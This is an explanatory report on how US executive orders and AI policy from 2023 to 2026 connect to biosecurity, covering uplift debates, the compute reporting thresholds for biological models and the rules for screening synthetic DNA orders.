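# AI regulation, synthetic biology and biosecurity rules

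## What synthetic biology is and how AI could change its misuse

Synthetic biology is the engineering of organisms or their parts, often from DNA that a scientist designs on a computer and orders from a company. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, noted in 2018 that the field's definition was still unsettled, though its practitioners share the engineering habits of using standard parts, software models and prototypes, and of building and testing repeatedly. One familiar product is a COVID-19 vaccine. Its makers worked from the virus's gene sequence and gave the first trial doses 66 days after the sequence was published, according to *Synthetic/Engineering Biology*, a report for the US Congress (Kuiken, 2022).

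The ability to turn a computer file into living material worries governments because someone could use it to make a pathogen or a toxin. Most rules against that are older than modern AI and cover physical things such as pathogen samples, laboratory work and DNA shipments. Since 2023 governments have also written AI rules that mention biology. Whether the two sets of rules overlap depends on which stage of the work each one covers.

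### From a sequence to an organism

Biologists describe synthetic biology as a cycle of design, build, test and learn. In the design stage, a scientist picks a DNA sequence from a database or writes a new one to give a cell some function. In the build stage, a company or a benchtop synthesizer in the scientist's own laboratory makes the DNA, and the scientist puts it into cells. In the test stage, the scientist checks whether the cells behave as predicted. In the learn stage, the scientist enters the results into a computer to guide the next design.

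Design and learning need a computer, data and knowledge of biology, while building and testing need materials, equipment and people with laboratory skills. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) treats building as the key stage because it turns digital output into something physical. Testing matters almost as much. Kuiken (2023) told Congress in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences* that most computer predictions of new proteins had in the past been inaccurate, and the proteins failed to function in a living organism. Newer AI tools seem to have reduced the number of failures, but someone still has to make the molecule and test whether it works.

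Robots can do some of the bench work. In 2025 the National Academies judged that automated laboratories were expensive, mostly built for one purpose and still dependent on a lot of human input. Automation has advanced slightly since then. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites three experiments in which a language model wrote the instructions for a laboratory robot and the robot assembled the DNA correctly.

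The build stage became a security question in 2002, when three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from live virus. The result did not surprise specialists. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the underlying science back to 1981. But the result changed the policy argument, because governments could no longer assume that controlling samples of a virus meant controlling the virus. DNA companies adopted synthesis screening, which means checking an order and the customer who places it before filling it. Epstein and colleagues also report that some biosecurity specialists have since warned against overstating the importance of the order itself, because a piece of DNA is only the start of a complicated process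 and there are other ways to obtain a pathogen.

### Accidents, misuse and research that serves both ends

Biosafety aims to prevent accidents in legitimate research, such as a laboratory infection or the escape of a harmful agent. Biosecurity aims to stop people from creating, acquiring or releasing such an agent deliberately or without authorization. A laboratory can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a safety cabinet protects a technician from a spill but doesn't stop a colleague who means harm.

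Chan and colleagues make roughly that distinction, but others define biosecurity differently. The World Health Organization's 2024 laboratory guidance includes accidental loss, and its definition, quoted in Health Policy Watch's *Biosecurity Guide Warns of Risks from AI, Cyber-attacks and Amateur Experiments*, also covers equipment, information and technology. Under that definition, a laboratory could have to secure an AI model or a dataset.

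Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to do harm. Such misuse is hard to prevent through legislation because, as the National Academies point out, researchers develop countermeasures with the same experiments and tools that could make a pathogen harder to counter. Basic research also advances in small increments, so it is hard to tell in advance which findings deserve protection.

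AI systems can be dual-use in the same way. Kuiken recounts a thought experiment at a drug company whose AI model normally penalized toxic molecules. The company retrained the model to favor them, and in under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates. These were chemicals, not organisms, and the company made none of them, so the exercise provides little evidence of how many would have worked. But it took only a small change to turn the software from a beneficial use to a harmful one.

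### Two kinds of AI and two worries

A general-purpose AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, handles many kinds of tasks. Developers train it largely on text, including scientific papers, and people use it to look up information, plan work and solve problems. Scientists use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on biological data, to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological parts. The best-known of these tools is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Its developers trained it on the structures of about 200,000 proteins.

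The term "biological design tool" comes from Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), which distinguishes the risks of these tools from those of general-purpose models. General-purpose models could let more people do what experts can already do, while design tools could let experts make something that nobody can make today, which Sandbrink called raising the ceiling of harm. If both were widely used without safeguards, more people would be able to cause this greater harm. He described most of this as speculative at the time.

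The main doubt about wider access concerns tacit knowledge, the laboratory skills that people rarely write down. Sandbrink argued that a chatbot can do little to teach muscle memory, such as how to handle a pipette. Software can more easily pass on undocumented tweaks to a procedure, which a colleague could put into words, and know-how scattered across several specialties. Better robots might one day make muscle memory matter less. He added that if AI merely makes difficult laboratory work look achievable, more people may try it, and that alone raises the chance that someone succeeds.

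Data relevant to the worry about new agents are scarce. In 2025 the National Academies concluded that existing design tools could produce simple molecules such as toxins, whose harm would probably be local, but that no tool could design a virus from scratch. Part of that assessment is now out of date, because researchers have since used two genome models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Chan and colleagues report that 16 of them were viable. The same review found no published case of AI designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory. An agent capable of large-scale harm would need several traits besides a novel sequence.

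The two kinds of system are also converging. Chan and colleagues mention that Claude, a general-purpose model from Anthropic, has designed new proteins on its own that bind to chosen targets, and that laboratory tests confirmed the designs. A rule written only for models trained on biological data might not cover a system like that.

### Uplift

Both worries are about uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI tool than with the resources they would otherwise have. If a chatbot correctly answers a question about pathogens but a search engine would have given the same answer just as fast, the uplift is zero, even if the answer looks alarming.

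In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots and obtained worrying information about pandemic pathogens. Sandbrink objected that no second group had looked for the same information on the internet. The National Academies added that the students' prompts were detailed and heavily guided, and may have contained the information the students were seeking. The exercise showed what chatbots would tell people, but without a comparison group it could not measure uplift, the help chatbots give beyond an internet search.

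How much AI helps also depends on who is using it. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask sharper questions and can judge the replies. Specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. A state program gains least in relative terms, but even a modest improvement could matter more there because the program already has the staff and equipment to act on it. Safeguards on the AI model do less good against a laboratory insider, who may already be past the checks that would stop an outsider.

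Uplift figures can also mislead when they are expressed as multiples. If a tool raises a beginner's success rate from 1 percent to 4 percent, the rate has quadrupled, but 96 attempts in 100 still fail. Controlled trials have so far found larger gains on computer tasks than at the laboratory bench, so a large multiple on a written or computer-based test does not imply an equally large increase in someone's ability to make anything.

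### Four kinds of rule

The rules in this field take four legal forms, which differ a good deal in force. The table describes how each works in the United States.

| Form | Whom it binds | What follows a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statute, with the regulations under it | Everyone within its terms, whoever pays for their work | The penalties in the law, such as fines or prison |
| Executive order | Federal agencies, which the president directs; private parties feel it through what the agencies then do | Usually no direct penalty for private parties; officials answer to the president |
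| Funding condition | Those who take the government's money | The agency can withhold or end the funding |
| Voluntary commitment | Those who sign up to it | No legal penalty as such; perhaps a loss of reputation or membership |

Statutes have the most force and are the hardest to correct. A 2004 US law made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with fines of up to $2 million and prison terms from 25 years to life. Congress defined the virus by genetic similarity, so broadly that the definition arguably covered the related virus in the smallpox vaccine. DNA makers feared that an ordinary order could involve them in a serious felony, and in 2006 a federal advisory board recommended repeal, as Epstein and colleagues recount. Laws this severe are uncommon in the field. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity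 Issues* (2026) finds no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the program for select agents, a list of especially dangerous pathogens and toxins.

An executive order is quicker to issue and undo than a law. President Biden's 2023 AI order led to a requirement that federally funded researchers buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace that requirement within 90 days. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months late.

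The new policy is again a funding condition. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires everyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. It does not cover laboratories that take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an article from July 2026, estimates that 25 percent of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding.

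Before these funding conditions, screening in the United States was voluntary. A government working group that first met in 2007 preferred guidelines because agencies could update them as the science changed and would not need to set up a regulator, according to Epstein and colleagues. This left enforcement weak. The government issued guidance only twice over the following decades, and *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026) notes that no binding mechanism enforced it. Much of AI safety policy in the United States is now in a similar position. Companies such as OpenAI publish their own frameworks for biological risk, and Congress has not given any agency broad authority over AI.

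### Where a rule can act

In 2007, three American research institutions identified three places to intervene: the companies that sell DNA, the owners of benchtop synthesizers, and the users of synthetic DNA with their institutions. All three lie at or after the build stage, and AI has added earlier places to intervene. In testimony to the House of Representatives, Pannu (2025) asked Congress to let a federal AI center define the narrow set of biological models that pose a risk to society, to have it track general-purpose models through testing, and to make sure that a review of laboratory biosafety rules covers AI-assisted design. She also wanted targeted controls on the biological data used to develop design tools.

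Rules can apply to general-purpose models or to biological design tools. A rule on general-purpose models binds their developers and may require tests or safeguards before release, but any limit affects a very large number of users who have no interest in pathogens. A rule on biological design tools affects fewer people but is difficult to apply, because academic groups build many of these tools and often publish them openly. Sandbrink warned that once a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) are public, anyone can remove the safeguards. Kuiken cautioned that limits on access, training data or functions could each make a tool worse at legitimate design.

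A rule can also apply only once someone plans a laboratory experiment. Reviewers then have a concrete plan to assess, with a named laboratory and a funder who can refuse. The US research policy of July 2026 largely takes this approach. According to the Congressional Research Service, it covers plans to create a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit purely computational work unless a country or other entity of concern is involved.

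Synthetic DNA is ordered after a sequence is designed and before the organism is made, so a check on orders applies whatever software produced the sequence. The duty falls on the supplier and the customer, not necessarily on the AI developer. Edward You, who represented the FBI when the government drafted its 2010 guidance, writes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) that the drafters had to find out what people were ordering and with what intent, but made much more progress on the first question.

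## How US executive orders on AI reached biology

DNA screening became part of US AI policy on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order covered topics from visas for AI researchers to labels for computer-generated images, and only a few of its pages dealt with biology. CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, said readers might be surprised to find DNA synthesis in an AI order.

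President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but he kept the plan for compulsory screening in a separate order on the safety of biological research, which he signed that May.

### The biology provisions of the 2023 order

Most of the provisions on biology in Biden's order were assignments to federal agencies, each with a deadline.

Two of the assignments were studies. The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, and how AI could help counter such threats. Its report to the president had to identify which types of AI model might pose these risks and recommend ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. The Department of Defense had 120 days to hire the National Academies to study how AI could both raise and lower biosecurity risks. The Academies also had to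 consider the national security implications of training AI models on biological data that the government owned or had paid for, especially data on pathogens.

Other provisions dealt with testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to start work on benchmarks for harmful AI capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity named as examples. The Department of Energy was to build tools to check whether a model's outputs could amount to biological or other threats, and to develop guardrails to reduce the risk.

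Biden also ordered agencies to review the data they publish for security risks. A council of federal data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for the reviews, and agencies then had 180 days to check their data inventories for anything that could help someone make a weapon, including by training an AI system on it. The order noted that a dataset can be harmless by itself but pose a risk when combined with other available information.

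The instructions on synthetic DNA were the most detailed. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework that would encourage suppliers to screen their orders. The framework was to include criteria for identifying risky sequences and methods for checking customers. NIST was to work with the industry on technical specifications. Once OSTP had issued the framework, agencies that fund the life sciences had another 180 days to require, as a condition of funding, that researchers buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it. Homeland Security was to design stress tests for the screening systems and report the results every year. The reason given in the order was that AI could substantially increase the risk of someone misusing synthetic DNA.

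### The lower threshold for biological models

Of these provisions, only the reporting rule put a duty on AI developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make demands of industry for national defense. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example was a model that made it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use weapons of mass destruction, including biological ones. Such a model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

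Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Until NIST issued guidance on testing, they also had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop, acquire or use biological weapons.

The Commerce Department was supposed to decide which models were large enough to report. Until it did, the order required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23, one-thousandth as many.

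The drafters did not explain in the text why the computing limit was lower for biological models than for general-purpose ones, and CSET's analysis covers only the effect, which was more oversight for biological models. The most likely explanation is that the limits used computing as a proxy for what a model can do, and biological models need less of it to become capable. A chatbot takes an enormous amount of computing to train because it learns from text on almost every subject. A model of proteins or genomes learns one subject from a narrower body of data, so it can become very good at that subject with far less. A single limit of 10^26 operations would probably have missed the design tools that worried specialists, while a single limit of 10^23 would have covered many language models of no special concern.

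The lower limit, 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, was a crude way to find dangerous models. It was based on the size of a training run and the type of data, and neither shows whether a model can do anything harmful. A chatbot that could also design proteins was subject to the higher limit because most of its training data were not biological sequences. The limits also fitted poorly with the definition of a dual-use foundation model, which required broad training data and at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). A smaller model trained only on genomes could exceed 10^23 operations without clearly meeting that definition, although the interim rule applied to "any model" above the limit.

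### Whom the order bound

The 2023 order on AI only partly extended AI regulation to synthetic biology. It led to a new rule for biologists, but the rule concerned the purchase of DNA, whether or not the buyer used AI. A federally funded biologist would have to use a supplier that screened, even if they designed every sequence by hand, while a biologist with only private money would not have to, even if they designed sequences with the most capable model available.

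The order didn't create a license for biological research or AI models. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policies, classes it as applying mainly to the government and not to the private sector. Developers of the largest models had to send the Commerce Department information, but the reporting rule didn't require its approval before they released a model. Biologists needed no new permission to use a design tool or run an experiment, but the order put pressure on them through their grants.

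Screening also long predated concern about AI, and biosecurity experts had wanted to make it compulsory for nearly two decades, according to CSET. The AI order provided an opportunity to do so, and its main innovation was to tie screening to research funding. When OSTP released its framework in April 2024, it presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI so that the country could benefit from AI in synthetic biology.

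CSET welcomed the funding condition but pointed out its main weakness, that it does nothing about a lone attacker without a federal grant. CSET argued that if the government is worried about that scenario, Congress has to make screening universal.

### What survived the revocation

When a president revokes an executive order, its instructions end, but reports that agencies have already written remain, and programs can continue if the new administration wants them. The biology provisions therefore had different outcomes.

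| Provision of the 2023 order | What happened to it |
| --- | --- |
| Reports on large models, with a lower threshold for biological ones | The president's instruction ended with the order; the AI order of June 2026 did not restore it |
| Homeland Security's report on AI and weapons | A one-time task, due in April 2024, with no continuing duty to revoke |
| National Academies study | The Academies published it in 2025 |
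| Testing of AI models for biological risk | A center at NIST tests models under voluntary agreements |
| Security reviews of federal data | The president's instruction ended with the order |
| Screening framework and funding condition | President Trump called for a replacement in May 2025, and the White House released it in November 2026 |
| Technical standards for screening | NIST has the job again under the 2026 screening policy |

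The reporting threshold was the biggest loss for anyone who wanted the government to know about powerful biological models. The order itself set the interim figure of 10^23 operations, so revoking the order removed the threshold's legal basis, and Congress has not enacted a replacement.

Testing continued, but it is voluntary for companies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes agreements under which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examines models from major developers before release, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The Biden administration set up this process, and the Trump administration kept it. The government may now learn more about the biological risks of a participating company's model than it would have from a written report, but it may learn nothing if a company declines to take part.

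NIST also continued its work on DNA screening, and its page for the program, *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, was still being updated in August 2026, three months before the new policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, that policy makes NIST responsible for both the standards and the protocols for testing suppliers. In 2023, Biden had assigned the stress tests to the Department of Homeland Security.

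Screening had political support that the reporting rule lacked. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, the August 2026 policy brief, attributes the momentum behind screening to national security concerns in both parties, companies that want screening required by law, and a series of biosecurity incidents. A new administration could therefore drop the AI order and keep its DNA screening rule.

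### Screening moves to a biosecurity order

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order doesn't mention AI. It mainly concerns dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make an infectious agent or toxin more harmful in one of several listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. He called for an end to federal funding of such research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. Within the United States, agencies were to suspend federally funded research of this kind at least until a new policy was ready.

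In the order's one paragraph on screening, Trump gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the 2024 framework. The aim was much the same as Biden's, since both orders call for "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. Another paragraph gave OSTP 120 days, until 2 September 2025, to revise or replace the government's 2024 policy on dual-use research and on pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

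The new order went further than Biden's, which had relied on research funding alone. It called for a strategy, due within 180 days, to govern dangerous research done without federal money and to achieve screening in those settings too. If the government lacked the legal powers for this, OSTP was to send the president a proposal for legislation.

Trump's order also set heavier penalties. Biden's order had suggested that a supplier could show it followed the framework by signing an attestation. Trump told agencies to write new terms into every life-science grant and contract. One makes compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay. That term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue recipients who obtain its money by deception. Other terms let an agency treat a researcher's violation as the institution's, cut off current funding immediately and bar the violator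 from federal life-science grants for up to five years. Universities therefore have a strong financial reason to police laboratory purchases, even though the rule is still only a condition of funding.

That month, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, welcomed the stronger screening requirements. But it warned that the order put at risk research that protects Americans from biological threats and helps the world prepare for pandemics.

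### Two missed deadlines

OSTP met neither deadline. The 2026 research policy, dated 20 July, was 321 days late, and the 2026 screening policy was 459 days late.

Researchers could not easily tell which rules applied to synthetic DNA in the meantime. OSTP had revised the 2024 framework in September 2024 and given federally funded researchers a grace period until April 2025, which ended only weeks before Trump ordered a replacement. His order did not cancel the 2024 framework, but it told agencies to make researchers use suppliers that followed the "updated" framework, which did not exist yet. The rules researchers had to follow therefore depended on what each agency had written into each award.

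The 2024 policy on pathogen research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, the day after Trump signed an order to revise or replace it. Institutions had already prepared for the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. They now had no reliable date for its replacement. The order also called for dangerous gain-of-function research to be suspended in the meantime, but how the suspension applied depended on guidance from the Office of Science and Technology Policy and on the terms of existing grants. The order did not affect the select agent rules, because they rest on a statute.

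On 24 June 2026, US Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, that more than 400 days had passed and it was still unclear whether a new framework existed. He asked for its status and release date, whether OSTP thought the government should regulate the use of AI in biology, and whether it needed more authority from Congress. He wanted answers by 17 July. The research policy came out on 20 July, but the screening policy didn't come out until November.

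A senator's letter shows that more than a year after the president set a 90-day deadline, the senator could not find out from public sources whether the rule existed. The letter is a request for information and doesn't prove that suppliers had stopped screening. Many had screened voluntarily for years.

### Biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

While OSTP was still working on the framework, the White House brought screening back into AI policy. In July 2025 it published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security* places among the administration's efforts to cut AI regulation. But the plan also has a short section on biosecurity, which starts from the concern that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens.

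It makes three recommendations. The first is to require every institution that receives federal research money to use DNA suppliers and synthesis equipment with robust screening of sequences and customers, and to enforce the requirement instead of relying on voluntary attestation. The second is for OSTP to work with government and industry on a way for suppliers to share data about customers who may be fraudulent or malicious. The third is for NIST's AI center, national security agencies and research institutions to build and maintain tests of AI models for national security risks.

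The plan is a list of recommendations, so it did not by itself bind any researcher or company. Its main recommendation on biology repeats what Trump had already ordered in May. The plan is more important as evidence of the administration's preferences. The administration saw AI as a reason for stricter checks on DNA orders, but it did not propose licensing biological models or reviving the 10^23 threshold.

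In November 2025 the White House issued the next major order on AI and science, which launched the Genesis Mission. This Department of Energy program aims to speed up the use of AI for scientific discovery, with its resources on a secure, unified platform.

### The AI orders of 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. The order is about cybersecurity and covers protecting government networks, finding and repairing weaknesses in software, and prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It doesn't mention biology, biosecurity or synthetic DNA.

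This order created a new category of AI model, the "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on a classified assessment of their advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A model that was unusually helpful with pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Any federal test of its biological abilities would have to come from the separate voluntary agreements with NIST's center.

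Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines before companies can sell them. The final text rules that out. Its section on frontier models does not authorize any mandatory license, clearance or permit for developing or releasing an AI model.

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September that agencies would replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" under a later order, number 14434. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order puts no obligations on private parties and does not require agencies to change existing regulations, contracts or grants. Also on 29 September, six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that lists biosecurity among the areas for their internal controls, according to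 Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The September order gives Trump's science adviser until late November 2026 to propose a statutory definition of "super intelligence", which might change or replace the existing definition of AI. Arnold & Porter note that only Congress can adopt the proposed definition, and that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that use the current one. The federal requirement to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers would not change, because it depends on who funds the research, not on whether the researcher uses AI.

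## How orders for synthetic DNA are screened

DNA suppliers that screen their orders check who the customer is and whether the sequence resembles one from a dangerous pathogen or toxin before making anything. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* compares this to a security check. The aim is to stop suppliers from shipping dangerous genetic material unexamined, not to review every biology experiment.

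American suppliers have long screened orders for synthetic DNA voluntarily. The 2026 screening policy will require screening by suppliers that sell to federally funded life scientists, and NIST will test whether their screening works.

### One order from start to finish

When a university biologist orders a gene by uploading its sequence to a supplier's website, the supplier first checks the biologist's identity. For a regular customer at a known institution, this may only require looking at the account. A fuller check, known as verifying legitimacy, establishes whether the customer has a believable scientific use for the DNA and works somewhere that could carry it out. HHS, the US health department, advises suppliers to verify legitimacy whenever a customer wants to buy certain benchtop synthesizers or places an order containing a sequence of concern, meaning a stretch of DNA or RNA that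 contributes to a pathogen's or toxin's ability to cause harm.

Software compares the sequence a biologist orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins and scores how similar they are. If it finds no worrying match, the supplier makes the DNA.

If there is a match, an employee takes over. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes that suppliers like his then investigate the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence. A match is not evidence of bad intent, because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order a gene from a dangerous virus. The same order from a person with no laboratory would be hard to explain, so the reviewer needs to know about both the sequence and the customer.

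The supplier can fill the order, hold it while asking for more information, or refuse it. Refusal ends only that sale, but the supplier can also report the order to the authorities, who can then investigate the customer.

### False alarms and missed matches

A false alarm is a harmless order that the software flags. False alarms happen mainly because living things share a lot of DNA. A dangerous bacterium and its harmless relatives use many of the same genes to grow and divide, so a match to one of those genes is weak evidence that the order is dangerous.

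Screening produces many false alarms for each order that should be stopped, because such orders are rare. Suppose a supplier receives 100,000 orders, 5 of which it should stop, and its software flags all 5 along with 1 percent of the harmless orders. Reviewers then have to clear about 1,000 false alarms, or 200 for every order they should stop.

The US government and the industry disagreed early on about how to screen orders. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* (2010), the first federal guidance, recommended a "Best Match" rule, under which an order counts as a sequence of concern if its closest match in the database comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, had its members use a more laborious method, in which a person reviewed the complete list of matches. The Scientist's *Biotechs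 Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* reports that the federal method examined sequences at a higher resolution and had a clear criterion, but that relying on a single match was limiting. HHS acknowledged the criticism but replied that it would be hard to write clear and consistent criteria for when a person should review an order further.

Every supplier can apply a fixed screening rule in the same way, and an inspector can check that it did. Human reviewers can notice things the rule leaves out, but they may disagree with each other, and employing them costs money.

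Later rules kept the Best Match test and added exceptions to reduce false alarms. Under the 2024 framework, a match did not count if the same sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin, according to guidance from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

A missed match is a harmful sequence that the software passes. This can happen because the sequence isn't in the database or isn't similar enough to anything in it. Human review can't correct these errors, since reviewers normally see only flagged orders. A supplier can find out how much its software misses only by testing it with sequences whose correct result is already known.

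ChinaTalk's article argues that a system can work 99.9 percent of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent person gets past it. That is true of DNA screening, but a person whose order was missed would have much more work to do before they had a weapon.

### Why screening costs weigh more as DNA gets cheaper

In an older WNYC radio story, *As Made-To-Order DNA Gets Cheaper, Keeping It Out Of The Wrong Hands*, Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, explained that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening them stays roughly fixed. Software can do most of the screening, but a well-paid employee has to review anything close to a match to work out what it is, who ordered it and whether that person is allowed to have it.

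As a hypothetical example, if screening costs a supplier $5 per order on average, that is 1 percent of the price of a $500 gene but 10 percent of the price of a $50 gene. Screening therefore takes up much more of the supplier's margin on the cheaper gene.

Gammack adds that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning away revenue, and that a competitor who skips it may win the sale. The preamble to the 2026 policy acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete against firms that skip safeguards, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

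In the radio story, Gronvall proposed requiring all federally funded researchers to order from companies that follow the guidelines. Screening would then bring in customers rather than just being a burden. The US government adopted this approach in 2024 and kept it in 2026.

Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) argue in *Competitive Compliance* that compulsory screening would bring substantial benefits at modest cost. They cite a UK-focused analysis that estimated about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on a guess about how many attacks screening would prevent and how much damage they would do. Hovde and Weathers also work for an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation. But the costs are easier to estimate than the benefits, and the suppliers who would bear much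 of the cost are among those asking for a binding rule.

### Guidance and self-attestation, 2010 to 2024

HHS published a draft of its first guidance in November 2009, received 22 responses, and issued the final version in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and applied to companies that sold double-stranded DNA, the form in which cells store their genes.

In October 2023, HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* replaced the department's earlier guidance. The new version covered RNA as well as DNA and included advice for customers, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesizers. The department's preparedness office, ASPR, summarizes the main recommendations in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*. Everyone who passes on a sequence of concern should verify that the recipient is legitimate and record the transfer. Makers of benchtop synthesizers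 should ensure that sequences of concern are identified before the machine produces them.

In its voluntary 2023 guidance, HHS also advised suppliers to keep screening for regulated pathogens and toxins and, over time, to widen the search to every sequence that scientists recognize as contributing to disease or toxicity. HHS made this expansion depend on better information about what sequences do and on better screening methods.

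The funding condition came with OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). According to a supplier checklist from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, but could use commercial software, open-source software or a system of their own. Where NIST had standards, suppliers were supposed to use them to decide whether their chosen system was good enough.

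Suppliers attested to their own compliance with the framework. CDC, the federal public health agency, drew up a form for this but let companies use another format. Self-attestation is cheap and quick, and it gives customers a record to keep. But a company with weak software could sign the form in good faith, because the form did not test the software. Gammack describes the industry's own arrangement in similar terms, saying that companies agreed on how to behave and then asked one another to comply.

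### The 2026 screening policy

The White House released the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, on 5 November 2026. The table compares it with the 2024 framework, using NTI's account of the new policy and the Johns Hopkins checklist for the old one.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy from approved suppliers | Recipients of federal life-science funding | The same, including those who receive part of another institution's grant |
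| Screening software | The supplier's choice | A screener that NIST has verified |
| Length | Each stretch of 200 nucleotides, with a change due in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Proof | The supplier's own declaration | Certification, with tests by NIST |
| Reports | Suppliers report suspicious orders | Screeners report flagged orders; suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve |
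| Benchtop synthesizers | Rules on selling the machine | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorized |

The policy's term for an approved company is "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must put every order of at least 50 nucleotides through a verified screener, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Fifty nucleotides is short, since a typical gene has hundreds or thousands.

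The policy separates the supplier, which makes and sells the DNA, from the screener, which compares the sequences. Under the 2024 framework, a company could do both jobs with software that no outsider had examined. Now the comparison must use a system that NIST has verified. This should make results more consistent across suppliers, but an error in a widely used screener would affect every supplier that relies on it.

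Suppliers used to decide for themselves whether an order was suspicious enough to report. Under the new policy, verified screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they could not resolve. NIST will set standard timelines and procedures. The FBI may therefore learn about customers whom a supplier would have turned away without reporting. It may also receive many reports of harmless orders, and the number will depend on how carefully NIST distinguishes a match from a flag.

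Screening happens once, based on what biologists know at the time. The eight-year records let the supplier look up who ordered a sequence if biologists later discover that it is harmful or investigators find it somewhere it should not be.

The penalties apply to people and institutions that take federal money. These penalties, which President Trump called for in May 2025, are possible liability under the False Claims Act, immediate loss of funding and up to five years without federal grants. A university that drew on a grant while knowingly buying from an uncertified supplier could face a claim that it had obtained the money dishonestly. A supplier that falls short would presumably lose its certification and its federally funded customers.

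The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, so the policy takes full effect in October 2027. It calls for a review at least every four years. Because it is executive policy, not a statute, a later administration can revise it at any time.

### Benchtop synthesizers

A laboratory that makes its own DNA on a benchtop synthesizer places no order for a supplier to check. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, written before the new policy, warned that national and international rules did not deal adequately with these machines, especially as AI improves.

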